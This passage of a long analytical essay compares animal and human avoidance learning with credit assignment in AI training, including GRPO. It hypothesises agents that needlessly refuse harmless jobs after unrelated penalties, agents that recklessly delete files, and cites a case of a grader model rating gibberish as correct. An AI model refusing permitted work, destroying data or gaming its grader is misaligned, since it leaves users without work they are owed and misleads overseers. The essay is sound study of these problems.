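| Unaware | No | Yes | 191 (47%) | 126 (47%) |
| Compulsive | No | Only slightly | 109 (27%) | 71 (27%) |

The word "compulsive" describes only what these people did, not why. Zeng and colleagues considered whether the compulsive and unaware groups were clicking out of habit. After each round, they asked people how they had divided their clicks between the planets and which division would have earned the most points. People in every group described their own clicking accurately and tended to think it was the best strategy, so the compulsive and unaware groups were choosing deliberately, based on a mistaken belief.

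Once an explanation corrected their belief about the cause of the attacks, people in the unaware group avoided the pirates' planet about as well as people who had worked out the cause themselves. In both studies, about 64% of the people who had not learned from the attacks changed their behaviour after the explanation.

The compulsive group is harder to explain. They had passed the same quiz, but on average they still blamed the safe planet more than the others did. Yet many of them corrected their beliefs and still kept clicking much as before. Zeng and colleagues think these people failed to turn what they knew into a plan. Or they may have seen little need to change. Among the students who faced a 20% chance of a ship, the compulsive group had gained an average of 272 points in the round before the explanation, while the unaware group had lost 315. But this difference accounted for only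 about 5% of the variation in who ended up in which group.

Zeng and colleagues retested 128 participants six months later, with the planets and ships reassigned at random. People tended to end up in the same group as before, so the groups do not seem to be a matter of luck.

### Frequent small losses and rare large ones

The 2023 experiments also varied how hard it was to find the cause. Delaying the ship by up to three seconds after a click made no reliable difference, but people avoided the pirates' planet more when each click had a 40% chance of attracting a ship than when the chance was 20% or 10%.

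By itself, this result has the same weakness as the older experiments, because more ships meant larger losses. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues therefore compared two versions of the game with the same average loss of 4% per click. In one, a click had a 40% chance of triggering an attack that took 10% of the player's points. In the other, it had a 10% chance of triggering an attack that took 40%. People avoided the planet more when the attacks were frequent and mild, and Zeng and colleagues found the same. This is the best evidence for the pessimistic view, because severity did not make up for rarity.

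Everyone played for the same nine minutes, so people in the version with rare attacks had fewer attacks to learn from. The experiment therefore doesn't show that each rare attack taught them less. Gallistel's theory could explain the poorer learning. If someone clicks equally on both planets, attacks are twice as common per click on the pirates' planet as per click overall, whether the chance of an attack is 10% or 40%. This ratio, the informativeness, is 2 in both versions, so people should need the same number of attacks to learn, which takes longer when attacks are rare. Researchers could test this by letting everyone play until they had been attacked the same number of times.

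People who had experienced rare attacks were also more likely to end up in the compulsive group, so the explanation helped them less. This effect is harder to attribute to a shortage of attacks. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues call it a punishment trap and suggest that people may discount information that conflicts with their beliefs. Someone who has clicked on a planet dozens of times with few bad results has some reason to doubt a warning about it.

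### Choices with a rare loss

People can also fail to avoid a rare bad outcome when its cause is obvious. In experiments on this, people choose repeatedly between two options and see the results, but are not told the odds. They usually behave as if rare outcomes were rarer than they are, which psychologists call underweighting. Prospect theory, an account of risky choice, predicts that people who read the odds will do the opposite.

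Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave such tasks to 110 people and to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, the safe option always paid nothing. The gamble paid 1 point nine times in ten and lost 10 points the rest of the time, so its average payoff was slightly negative:

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1

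Over 100 rounds, people chose the gamble 71% of the time. After every round they saw what both options had paid, so they must have known where the losses came from.

One explanation is that people rely on a small number of past rounds. Someone who considers only the last five will find no loss among them 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the gamble will seem to always win. In a task with the signs reversed, where the gamble usually lost 1 point but occasionally won 10, people chose it only 28% of the time, although it was slightly better on average. So they were neglecting rare outcomes in general, rather than being especially willing to risk losses.

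People were most likely to choose the gamble three rounds after it had lost 10 points, and they were most cautious much later. Those who had just played safe switched to the gamble more often after seeing it lose 10 points (58%) than after seeing it win 1 (48%). Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this to a general tendency to change course after a surprise.

The models took the gamble even more often than people did. Horowitz and Plonsky gave them the earlier results in one of two ways, either as an ordinary conversation or as a full record repeated before every choice. They then compared each choice with a simple rule, which was to pick whichever option had paid more in the previous round:

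| | Chose the gamble | Choices that matched the rule |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 67% |
| Gemini, full record | 74% | 81% |
| Gemini, conversation | 85% | 94% |
| GPT, full record | 90% | 98% |
| GPT, conversation | 82% | 91% |

After a loss, the models avoided the gamble for one round and then mostly went back to it. A learner that followed this pattern exactly would choose the gamble 90% of the time, because that is how often it wins. Even with access to every past result, the models apparently did not identify which option had the higher average payoff.

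This result is probably weak evidence about current AI agents. Both models date from 2024, were small and cheap for their time, and had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't calculate first. A model that can reason before it answers could easily add up the payoffs. The penalty for gambling was also small, since someone who took the gamble every time would lose only about 10 points over 100 rounds.

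The hot stove effect, a lasting bias against options that went badly early, predicts too much avoidance rather than too little. It depends on learners no longer seeing an option's outcomes once they stop choosing it. In these tasks, all participants saw what the gamble would have paid even when they didn't choose it, so bad early outcomes could not cause lasting avoidance in this way.

### What the view predicts about AI

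If this view is right, an agent that is seldom penalized for reckless deletions will usually keep making them. If one reckless deletion in fifty draws a penalty, the agent has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of making fifty without a penalty. A penalty that does come may look like bad luck. Agents trained this way would more often stay reckless than start refusing harmless clean-up jobs.

The experiments support the first part of this prediction better than they support the comparison with needless caution. In the pirate game, clicking was the only way to earn points, so people who didn't know the cause had good reason to keep clicking on both planets. The rats, similarly, were working for food. An agent that earns its reward only by finishing jobs is in a similar position. But if training rewards refusals as highly as finished jobs, the agent loses no reward by being cautious, and the result could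 be very different.

If this view is right, explaining a penalty should also help more than making it larger. An agent that reads "you lost points because you deleted a folder without checking for a backup" doesn't have to work out which action caused the penalty. A system that learns only from scores can't use that explanation, but it would get much the same information from a grader that scored each step separately.

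Severity may matter more in reinforcement learning than it did in the pirate game, because many training methods change the weights more when the penalty is larger. Penalizing one reckless deletion in ten by 40 points averages 4 points per deletion, as does penalizing four in ten by 10 points. Over thousands of deletions, the two schedules might teach a model equally well. The prediction is therefore strongest when penalties are few, or when an agent learns by reading about its past results.

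Developers could test this by training agents under both schedules and explaining the penalties to half the agents in each group. If the view is right, agents with frequent small penalties should stop making reckless deletions sooner, and the explanation should help more than the larger penalty does. The developers would also have to count how often agents refuse harmless jobs, because if the agents with rare penalties mostly became too cautious, the view would be wrong about them.

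Asking the agents whether they understood the rule would not be enough, because everyone in the compulsive group had answered that question correctly a few minutes before they went back to trading with the pirates' planet.

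## The view that mistaken avoidance lasts because it is never tested

This view explains why mistaken blame lasts, whereas the earlier views try to explain what a learner blames, or why it blames nothing. A learner that blames a harmless act tends to stop doing it, and so never finds out that the act is harmless.

Suppose the agent on the server decides that the finance team's folders caused its penalty and turns down every later job that involves them. It then gets no more penalties over those folders, whether or not they were dangerous. This is true whether the agent blamed the folders because it had touched them recently or because they looked important.

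### Dogs that kept jumping

In 1953 Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne trained dogs in a box with a barrier across the middle. As a signal, the light on the dog's side went out and a gate above the barrier rose. A dog that didn't soon jump to the other side got a strong shock. The dogs learned to jump in time, and they kept jumping long after Solomon and Wynne turned off the shock for good. A dog that always jumps in time has the same experience whether the shock is on or off.

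Solomon, Wynne and Leon Kamin then tried to get rid of the habit. According to *Avoidance learning*, a review by Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015), the dogs kept jumping even after the researchers had repeatedly given the signal without a shock. The researchers also put a sheet of glass above the barrier, so that the dogs couldn't jump and would find out that no shock came. Being unable to jump frightened the dogs again, but the procedure got some of them to give up the habit.

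### Two-factor theory

Early behaviourists found avoidance puzzling. When a dog jumps in time to avoid a shock, the only result is that no shock comes, and shocks are absent nearly all the time anyway. *Safety out of control* (2016) points out that it is hard to see how something that doesn't happen can reinforce behaviour.

The psychologist Orval Mowrer proposed an answer called two-factor theory. The dog first learns to fear the signal through Pavlovian conditioning. Jumping then takes the dog away from the signal, and the drop in fear rewards the jump. On this theory, the dog jumps to escape the signal, and avoiding the shock is only a by-product.

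If Mowrer was right, a dog that has met the signal many times without a shock should fear it less, get less relief from jumping, and gradually stop jumping. Krypotos and colleagues count the persistent jumping of Solomon's dogs as one of the strongest objections to the theory.

A dog that jumps within a second or two has hardly experienced the signal without a shock, so the objection isn't decisive. Solomon and Wynne argued in 1954 that a dog that jumps quickly gets away before its fear can build up, and that the fear lasts because the dog so rarely feels it. They called this anxiety conservation. The dogs' renewed fear behind the glass supports their argument.

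Other findings are harder for Mowrer's two-factor theory to explain. Krypotos and colleagues cite experiments in which animals learned to avoid shocks even though their response did not turn off the warning signal. Rats can also learn to avoid shocks that come at fixed intervals with no signal at all, though defenders of the theory reply that the passage of time can act as a signal. Patients who face something they fear in therapy improve about equally whether they leave while their fear is high or wait until it is low. The theory implies that leaving early should reward escape and so make avoidance worse.

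### Safety as a reward

If escaping from the signal isn't essential, something else must keep the dogs jumping. Safety may itself be a reward. Rats learn to press a bar faster if pressing gives them access to a safe place than if it only cancels the shock. If the far side of the barrier works the same way, every jump ends in a reward, even after the shocks have stopped.

Seligman and Johnston proposed a different explanation, based on what the animal expects. A trained dog expects a shock if it stays and no shock if it jumps. Each jump confirms that jumping is safe but provides no evidence about staying. The dog can keep jumping without much fear because it expects jumping to prevent the shock.

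Reinforcement learning models combine parts of these theories. Many have an actor and a critic. The critic learns how good or bad each situation is, and the actor uses the critic's estimates to learn what to do. *Absence of "Warm-Up" during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* (2014) traces this division to both two-factor theory and theories based on expectation.

In *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*, Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues (2018) use a temporal-difference model to show how fear can fade while avoidance continues. The model divides the time between a warning light and a shock into six states, with the light at state 1 and the shock at state 6. While the animal can't escape, repeated shocks give all six states a negative value. Once it can jump to safety from state 1, that state no longer leads to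 a shock, so its value improves and the animal can wait there calmly. But the animal now rarely enters states 2 to 6, so their values stay negative after the shocks stop, and it keeps jumping to avoid them.

The animal in this model doesn't need to think about the shock. Psychologists call this habitual control, which relies on stored values, and distinguish it from goal-directed control, which relies on predicting what an act will lead to. Moutoussis and colleagues give the example of Susie, a patient who avoided coffee shops because she thought that everyone in them was well dressed and would mock her clothes. If she reasoned this way each time, her avoidance was goal-directed, and evidence about the customers should change it. If she had only learned to associate coffee shops with trouble, she might have to go into some and find that nothing happened before her avoidance changed.

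Susie tested her belief by standing outside a coffee shop for an hour and watching people go in. Most were casually dressed, and she said this alone gave her the courage to start going in herself. Her avoidance therefore seems to have been at least partly goal-directed.

Long practice might make avoidance more habitual and harder to stop. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* (2020), rats learned to step onto a platform when a tone warned of a shock. Some trained for 8 days and others for 20. For the next four days, the tone came without shocks while a barrier kept the rats off the platform. The rats that had trained for longer learned much less from this and kept stepping onto the platform afterwards. But they also froze more at the tone, so lasting fear could explain their persistence just as well as habit.

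### When protection gets the credit

The experiments with dogs can't show what the animals believed. *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs* (Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment with people, who could say how strongly they expected a shock. The participants first learned that certain signals came before a shock and that pressing a button would prevent it. The researchers then presented one of the signals repeatedly without a shock. Only one of the two groups could press the button during this stage.

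Finally, both groups saw the signal with no button available. The people who had gone without the button no longer expected a shock, and their skin conductance, a measure of sweating, changed little. The people who had been able to press it still expected a shock and still reacted strongly. Both groups had earlier seen the signal without a shock, but those with the button could believe that pressing it had prevented the shock. Lovibond and colleagues call this effect protection from extinction.

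A learner can approach what it fears and still not test the fear. Krypotos and colleagues describe people who are afraid of having a panic attack on a plane but will fly if they have pills in their pocket. Each uneventful flight could teach them that flying is safe, but they may conclude only that it is safe with pills.

Later studies have not always found this effect. *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* tested whether the effect depends on how complete the protection is. Some participants could prevent the threat entirely, some could only reduce it, and others had no protection. In both experiments, those who could prevent it entirely failed to learn that it was gone. This makes sense, because only complete protection can account for every safe outcome.

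The evidence from rats is less favourable to this view. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* (2024) reports three experiments in which rats that had learned to avoid shocks by using a platform lost their fear of the warning tone about as readily as rats that had never had that control. In two of the experiments, the platform was there throughout, so the avoiders could have kept protecting themselves. But they may have been calm because they had the platform, so their calmness doesn't show what they would have expected without it. In the third experiment, which removed the platform, the avoiders were warier than the other rats on the first day, but their fear then faded too.

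Avoidance can also spread to things that nothing bad has ever followed. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment by Augustson and Dougher in which people learned to sort eight stimuli into two arbitrary groups. A shock then followed one member of one group. When people could press a button to avoid shocks, they pressed it for that stimulus and for others in its group, which a shock had never followed. An agent that treats payroll and invoices as the same kind of thing might likewise avoid both after one penalty involving invoices, and then not test whether either leads to a penalty.

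### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote that once a cat has sat on a hot stove lid, it will never sit on a hot one again, but it won't sit on a cold one either. In 2001 Jerker Denrell and James March drew on this remark to name the hot stove effect, a lasting bias against options that turned out badly at first.

Mistaken avoidance can last without fear or faulty reasoning. A learner that overrates an option keeps choosing it and soon discovers the error, but one that underrates an option stops choosing it, so the error remains. Across many learners and options, the remaining errors are therefore mostly underestimates.

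In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) shows that the bias arises even if learners only cut back on an option and never abandon it. Suppose many agents each use a new tool twice, and its results vary around a true average of zero. If an agent's average result is positive, it uses the tool ten more times, and if it is negative, only once more. Each agent then averages all its results.

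An agent whose first two results average +1 has a total of 2. Its next ten results should add nothing on average, so it can expect a final average of 2/12, or about 0.17. An agent whose first two results average −1 has only one more result, so it can expect a final average of −2/3, or about −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but a bad start affects the final average more.

If the results follow a normal distribution, the average bias is:

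bias = −σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the results, k is the number of uses at the start, h is the number of further uses after a good start, and l is the number after a bad start. With k = 2, h = 10, l = 1 and σ = 1, the bias is −0.141, and about 59% of the agents underestimate the tool. Raising σ to 5 makes the bias five times as large. The bias shrinks as agents collect more results, and it reverses if they use the tool more after a bad start than after a good one.

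Denrell also considers more careful, Bayesian learners, which allow for having little evidence. They start with correct beliefs about how good tools generally are and update them by the rules of probability. Their beliefs are right on average, but most of these learners still end up too pessimistic. If half of all tools are worse than zero, and agents use their tools in the same pattern as before, about 53% end up believing that their tool is worse than zero when the results are fairly consistent. About 58% do when the variance of the results is five times as large.

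These two findings are compatible because the pessimists have seen less evidence and so hold milder opinions, while a smaller number of optimists hold stronger ones, which balances the average. If a developer has thousands of agents, most could therefore be slightly too cautious about a useful tool even if they all reasoned perfectly.

### One unrelated penalty in ten

The effect is larger when a learner gives up completely. Suppose many agents do a useful task, such as compressing old logs, and each job has a 10% chance of being followed by a penalty for an unrelated reason. Each agent stops compressing logs for good after its first penalty. The chance that an agent gets through ten jobs without a penalty is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so about 65% of the agents will have stopped after ten opportunities, and eventually all of them will.

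Other rules give different results:

| What the agent does | Given up after 10 opportunities | After 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the first penalty | 65% | 99% |
| Stops after the second penalty | 26% | 97% |
| Stops after any penalty, but retries at one opportunity in ten and resumes if the retry goes well | 46% | 53% |
| Stops after any penalty, but sees what would have happened and resumes once it would have gone well | 10% | 10% |

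More patience only delays the problem. Occasional retrying keeps it from getting steadily worse, but about half of the agents are still avoiding a harmless task at any given time. Letting agents see what would have happened if they had tried the task works much better, because they can find out they were wrong without taking a risk.

Horowitz and Plonsky's language models behaved much like the agents in the last row. They usually went back to the gamble a round after a loss. Because the gamble was slightly bad, this was too little caution, and information about the option they hadn't chosen contributed to it.

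An agent that has stopped compressing logs can still learn from later penalties. The penalties have nothing to do with the logs, so it still gets them in one job out of ten. If it compared the penalty rates before and after it stopped, it would find that ΔP for compressing logs is zero. But an agent that refuses the whole job has no later outcomes to compare, and an agent that doesn't track the rates will probably blame something else for the next penalty.

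### When avoidance fades, and when it should last

Moutoussis and colleagues argue that avoidance can slow down how an animal corrects a false belief but can't preserve the belief forever, because animals don't avoid perfectly. In one experiment, rodents that had learned to avoid shocks by jumping at first jumped faster and faster after the shocks stopped. But an animal sometimes jumps late, finds that nothing happens, and jumps a little less quickly next time. After about 270 trials without shocks, the rodents were staying put past the time when the shock used to come. Animals learn this faster when their escape route is blocked, and therapists use the same principle when they ask patients to face what they fear without their usual precautions.

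The argument also applies to a Bayesian learner that sometimes does what it fears. If p is its belief that an act is harmless, and q is the chance that a dangerous act would cause no trouble on a given occasion, then after one uneventful try:

new belief that the act is harmless = p / [p + q(1 − p)]

This is always higher than p, unless the learner was already certain. The increase is larger when a dangerous act would bring a penalty more often. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that compressing logs is dangerous. If it thinks a dangerous act brings a penalty half of the time, ten uneventful tries raise its belief that the act is harmless from 20% to more than 99%. If it thinks the penalty comes only one time in ten, ten tries raise that belief to just 42%, and thirty raise it to 85%. When penalties are rare, false blame is therefore hard to correct even for an agent that retries. The agents in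 the third row of the table resumed after a single good result, which a careful learner might not do.

Anxious people often become more avoidant over time, which this argument can't explain. Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that some people treat a harmless outcome as a near miss. If Susie visited a coffee shop and felt anxious, she might conclude that she had narrowly escaped being mocked, and the visit would strengthen her belief. If this hypothesis is right, more experience won't always correct mistaken avoidance.

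Sometimes it makes sense not to retry. If one retry would settle the question, it is worth making when:

chance the act is harmless × future benefit > chance it is dangerous × cost of the harm

Suppose compressing logs would earn the agent one point in each of its next 100 jobs. If the agent estimates a 50% chance that compression is dangerous, retrying is worthwhile if the harm would lose it fewer than 100 points. If the harm would lose it 10,000 points, as the loss of every customer record might, the agent should retry only if it estimates the chance of danger at below about 1%. An agent that never retries may therefore be acting sensibly even if it is wrong about the danger.

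*On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) presents A-learning, an algorithm designed never to retry an action it has ruled out. In Ameloot's example, one action always earns 1 point, while another alternates between earning 5 points per use for 800 uses and losing 10 points per use for the next 800. A common reinforcement learning method with a constant learning rate keeps changing its estimate of the second action's value. A-learning rules that action out after its first loss.

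Ameloot proves that if there is a way to avoid every bad outcome, A-learning will not rule it out. But the proof assumes that only dangerous actions produce bad outcomes. If some penalties were unrelated to the actions they followed, the algorithm would permanently ban harmless actions. It also bans any action that leads to a situation where it has banned every available action, so one mistaken ban could lead to others.

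### What the view predicts about AI

If this view is right, needless caution in an AI agent will last wherever the agent's own choices determine what it sees next. An agent that can turn down jobs or choose its tools may never get evidence that its caution is needless. The caution should fade faster if someone else assigns the work, or if training makes the agent try several approaches to the same task. A written rule such as "never open the finance team's folders" could last for the same reason if the agent always obeys it.

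Early penalties should cause more avoidance than late ones. An agent penalised on its first job for the finance team has no good outcomes to weigh against the penalty and may never take another job from that team, whereas an agent that gets the same penalty after fifty good jobs has much less reason to stop. Two agents with identical abilities and the same number of unrelated penalties could therefore refuse different jobs because their penalties came at different times.

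Rare but large penalties could leave agents too cautious, rather than reckless as the pessimistic view predicts, if agents can stop an activity and don't see what would have happened had they continued. Denrell's formula implies that agents become more pessimistic about an activity when its results vary more, and rare, large penalties increase that variation.

Developers could test the prediction by giving agents an unrelated penalty on their first job for the finance team. Half the agents could then refuse finance jobs, while the other half would have to do one in ten. After a few hundred jobs, all the agents would be free to choose. If the view is right, those that had always been free to refuse should refuse more often. If both groups refuse equally often, something other than a lack of evidence is sustaining their caution.

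Requiring the agents to do the work may not be enough if they can protect themselves while doing it. An agent that asks for permission before opening each folder can attribute every good result to having asked. Developers could train some agents with the option to ask and others on the same jobs without it, then test both groups without it. If asking permission works like pressing Lovibond and colleagues' button, the agents that used to ask should then refuse harmless jobs that the others accept.

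## Whether delay and rarity mean the same thing in AI training

The five views rest on experiments with animals or people, so their predictions about AI hold only if AI training works in some of the same ways. A rat waits for a late shock, but a language model does nothing between finishing an answer and getting a score. Whether a penalty is "late" for the model therefore depends on the formula that divides the score among the steps that produced the answer.

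### One score for every step

Two kinds of formula are common. Both give each step an advantage, a number for how much better or worse things went than expected. Training makes steps with a positive advantage more likely and steps with a negative one less likely. In the temporal-difference version, which Zhang sets out, the system forecasts the final score at every step:

surprise = reward now + γ × next forecast − current forecast

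advantage = surprise now + γλ × next surprise + (γλ)² × the surprise after that, and so on

Here γ discounts later rewards, and λ controls how far back a prediction error affects earlier steps. If γλ is below 1, the formula has a delay gradient, much like an eligibility trace.

The other kind of formula scores the whole answer. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and every step in an attempt gets the same advantage:

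advantage = score of this attempt − average score of all the attempts

This formula has no term for time. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most methods for training language models give every token, or piece of text, the same signal. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training raises or lowers the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the score counts equally for the first token and the last.

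Suppose eight copies of the agent attempt the server job. Two of them delete the invoices folder at step three and lose ten points each. The other six leave it alone and lose nothing. The average score is −2.5, so each failed attempt has an advantage of −10 − (−2.5), or −7.5. For the temporal-difference formula, suppose that γλ is 0.9 and the system has not yet learned to forecast anything. The steps of a failed attempt then get these advantages:

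| Step | Temporal-difference | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3: deletes the invoices | −4.8 | −7.5 |
| 5: compresses old logs | −5.9 | −7.5 |
| 10: writes the summary | −10 | −7.5 |

Within one attempt, GRPO gives the deletion and the summary the same advantage, so only comparisons between attempts can separate them. All eight attempts included a summary, so the summary's advantages add up to 2 × (−7.5) + 6 × 2.5 = 0. Only the two failures included the deletion, so its advantages add up to 2 × (−7.5) = −15. GRPO can still penalize a harmless step that was more common in the failed attempts by chance. If both failures and two of the six successes compressed the logs, the advantages for compression add up to 2 × (−7.5) + 2 × 2.5 = −10.

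Delay therefore matters for a different reason in GRPO than in rats. Moving the deletion from step three to step nine would make no difference, but adding ninety harmless steps would, because GRPO would penalize them along with the deletion. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for any one action is roughly 100 times lower in a 100-turn task than in a single-turn task. Agents sometimes start repeating themselves, which researchers call an "echo trap", because the training signal is too noisy to separate useful actions from redundant ones.

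Some language-model training does have a delay gradient. One setting in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is γ = 1 and λ = 0.99. Although λ is close to 1, it applies at every token. If the forecasts are no use until the score arrives, the blame an action receives halves with every 69 tokens between it and the score, so a deletion a few thousand tokens before the end gets almost none.

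People may assign credit more like GRPO than the rat experiments suggest. Nguyen and colleagues compared people with several learning models in a navigation task with delayed feedback. The model that gave equal credit to every decision matched people's performance better than the models with exponential or temporal-difference credit, though none fully explained how people learned. The temporal-difference models learned more slowly than people at first but eventually outperformed them.

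### Innocent features that look guilty

A learner that ignores time still has to work out which feature of a job led to the penalty. Suppose there are 1,000 irrelevant features, such as the day of the week or a word in the request, and each is present in any given job half the time. The chance that a given feature is present in all of four penalised jobs is 0.5⁴, or one in 16, so about 62 irrelevant features will be present in all four. After ten penalised jobs, about one irrelevant feature will have been present in all of them.

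Unpunished jobs also help identify the cause. If the cause always brings a penalty, any feature that appears in an unpunished job can be ruled out, and each unpunished job eliminates about half of the remaining candidates.

| Penalised jobs | Unpunished jobs | Innocent features still suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 62 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 |

Six ordinary jobs that went well are as useful here as six more penalties, and they cost the company no invoices.

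This stops working if the true cause usually goes unpunished. Suppose that the agent deletes folders recklessly in 100 of its 200 jobs and gets a penalty for four of them. Reckless deletion then appears in 96 of the 196 unpunished jobs, and an irrelevant feature present in half of all jobs appears in about 98, so the unpunished jobs hardly help to tell the two apart. If the agent had instead deleted recklessly in only four jobs and got a penalty every time, the 196 unpunished jobs would have ruled out every other feature as the cause. The agent has good evidence about the cause only in the second case, even though it gets four penalties in 200 jobs in both.

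GRPO provides limited contrast because all eight attempts start from the same request and differ only in what the agent did. Training on the group makes deletion less likely in similar jobs, but the group contains no evidence about whether "similar" means jobs for the finance team, jobs with temporary-looking folders or all clean-up jobs. To learn which, the model needs training on other requests that share some of these features and end well, so developers add harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones.

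### Rare rewards and late rewards

An outcome can also be rare because few actions lead to it. Vastola and Rajan (2026) compared this kind of rarity with delay in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*. In their mathematical model, an agent makes a series of moves towards a target, and nearly all of its reward depends on where it ends up. Shrinking the target makes rewards rarer, and adding moves delays them.

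If the agent starts far from the target, the time it needs to learn is roughly proportional to

e^(d²/2) / d²

where d is the starting distance divided by the effective size of the target, which includes the agent's own random variation. Starting at a distance of five instead of four makes learning take more than 50 times as long. The agent learns only from attempts that end near the target, and these become extremely rare. The number of moves, by contrast, didn't affect how long the agent took to learn to reach the target. Late reward only added a second stage of learning. In a simulation with ten moves, the agent first reached the target by a crooked path and later straightened it to save effort.

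Vastola and Rajan also found ways to reduce the slowdown. If the agent varies its moves more when it is far from the target, learning time grows much more slowly, with the cube of the distance. Large differences in the situation between attempts can have a similar effect.

Vastola and Rajan make a good case that rarity is the worse problem, but their analysis leaves out random variation, the main reason late scores cause trouble in practice. They calculated the average course of learning over a very large number of attempts, so the variation that makes long jobs hard for GRPO cancels out. Their agent also chose all its moves in advance and had separate settings for each one, whereas a language model reacts to what happens and uses the same weights throughout. Vastola and Rajan don't claim that the result holds in every environment.

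They studied rewards. If hitting the target brought a penalty instead, the same equation would push the agent away from it, but more and more slowly, because an agent that seldom hits the target is seldom penalized. Training would therefore have little effect on the mistake once it became rare.

GRPO can also fail when penalties are too common. If all eight copies delete the invoices, they all score −10. The average is then −10 too, so every advantage is zero and the training changes nothing.

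### Finding the step that mattered

Developers can restart an attempt from the middle, which no animal can do. Zhang describes methods that do this from a chosen point and check how the new continuations end. Suppose that copies restarted just before step three lose the invoices a quarter of the time, and copies restarted just after the deletion always lose them. The expected score then falls only at step three, from −2.5 to −10, so these methods assign all the blame to the deletion.

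This works only if the developers restore everything that affects the outcome. Suppose an agent deletes folders only on days when a backup is running, its log doesn't include backups, and every job goes well. Deleting folders on other days might destroy data, or keeping them on backup days might fill the disk. The log would be identical in both cases. Zhang uses an example with this structure to prove that a text record may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or harmed.

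Another approach is to improve the forecasts. Manvi and colleagues trained a forecaster to predict how an unfinished attempt at a problem would turn out, using other attempts at the same problem and their scores. They used a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with up to 32 attempts at each maths problem. The forecaster's error was less than half that of an ordinary one at the beginning, middle and end of an attempt, and it fell as the forecaster was given more attempts.

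They then set λ to 0, so that each token's advantage was just the change in the forecast. The model's accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, depended heavily on the method:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| Copying successful attempts only | 13.0% |
| GRPO | 19.0% |
| Changes in an ordinary forecast | 11.5% |
| Changes in a forecast based on other attempts | 29.3% |

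Crediting parts of an answer separately worked worse than giving the whole answer one score until the forecasts were good enough. With λ at 0.99, the better forecaster made no real difference. These results come from one small model, on maths problems, after one short round of training.

Manvi and colleagues also tried giving a forecaster the attempt it was evaluating, along with its score, but the forecaster learned nothing useful. A forecaster given the server job's final score of −10 predicts −10 at every step, including the steps before the deletion, so its prediction doesn't change when the deletion happens. A job's final score doesn't identify the mistake without other jobs to compare it with.

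Other methods rely on rules of thumb about which steps tend to matter. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how improbable the agent's response was at each step with the average for the job, and uses this to mix two estimates of credit. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) shifts credit towards the tokens that most influence the final answer. Like prior expectations, these rules can mislead. If the agent deletes temporary-looking folders all the time, the deletion that destroyed the invoices won't look improbable. Its final summary might also read the same whether or not the invoices survived.

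Developers could also have a second language model score every step, but its scores can be wrong. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, described a case in which the scores suddenly became perfect. The answers had begun sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the scoring model rated as completely correct.

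### What a penalty changes

GRPO gives every step the same advantage, but this doesn't change every step equally. At each step, the model has a strength of preference for each thing it could do, and these preferences determine the probabilities. If we treat each step as a single choice, the preference for the chosen act changes by:

learning rate × advantage × (1 − probability of the act)

Suppose the agent had a 50% chance of deleting the folder and a 99% chance of writing a summary. The same penalty lowers its preference for deleting 50 times as much as its preference for writing a summary, because the chances of it choosing otherwise were 0.50 and 0.01. The penalty therefore mainly affects choices that could easily have gone another way, and has little effect on routine acts, harmful or not. If the agent had been 99% likely to delete the folder, the penalty would barely have lowered its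 preference for deleting.

The penalty also raises the preference for each alternative in proportion to how likely it already was. If the agent had a 40% chance of asking the user about the folder and a 10% chance of refusing the job, asking gains four times as much as refusing. If the figures were reversed, refusing would gain four times as much as asking. A low score doesn't show what the agent should have done, so the same penalty could produce sensible caution in one model and over-refusal in another.

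Failed attempts can still be valuable. In Manvi and colleagues' comparison, the GRPO model, which learned from both successes and failures, scored 19.0%, while the model that copied only successful attempts scored 13.0% despite having far more data. This suggests that discarding failures loses useful information. The methods also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the value of failures alone.

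### Whether animal learning is evidence about AI

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2022) summarises a theory by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, which assumes that human learning and AI training have a lot in common. When a person finds it rewarding to see a friend smile, for example, credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. Over time, such events build up "shards", influences on decisions that become active in particular situations.

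AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, describes shard theory in an interview with Pope as focusing on what AI training shares with human learning within a lifetime. *Shard Theory*, an overview, applies the theory to both people and AI models, and aims to explain how the pattern of rewards a learner receives shapes what it comes to value. If such an explanation is possible, a century of research on schedules of reward and punishment should be useful to AI developers.

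AI training has at least one close match for weakening the thoughts that led to a bad outcome. Many language models reason in writing before they act, and training often scores this reasoning along with the actions. When it does, a penalty for the server job would make the agent less likely both to write "this folder looks temporary, so I can delete it" and to issue the command.

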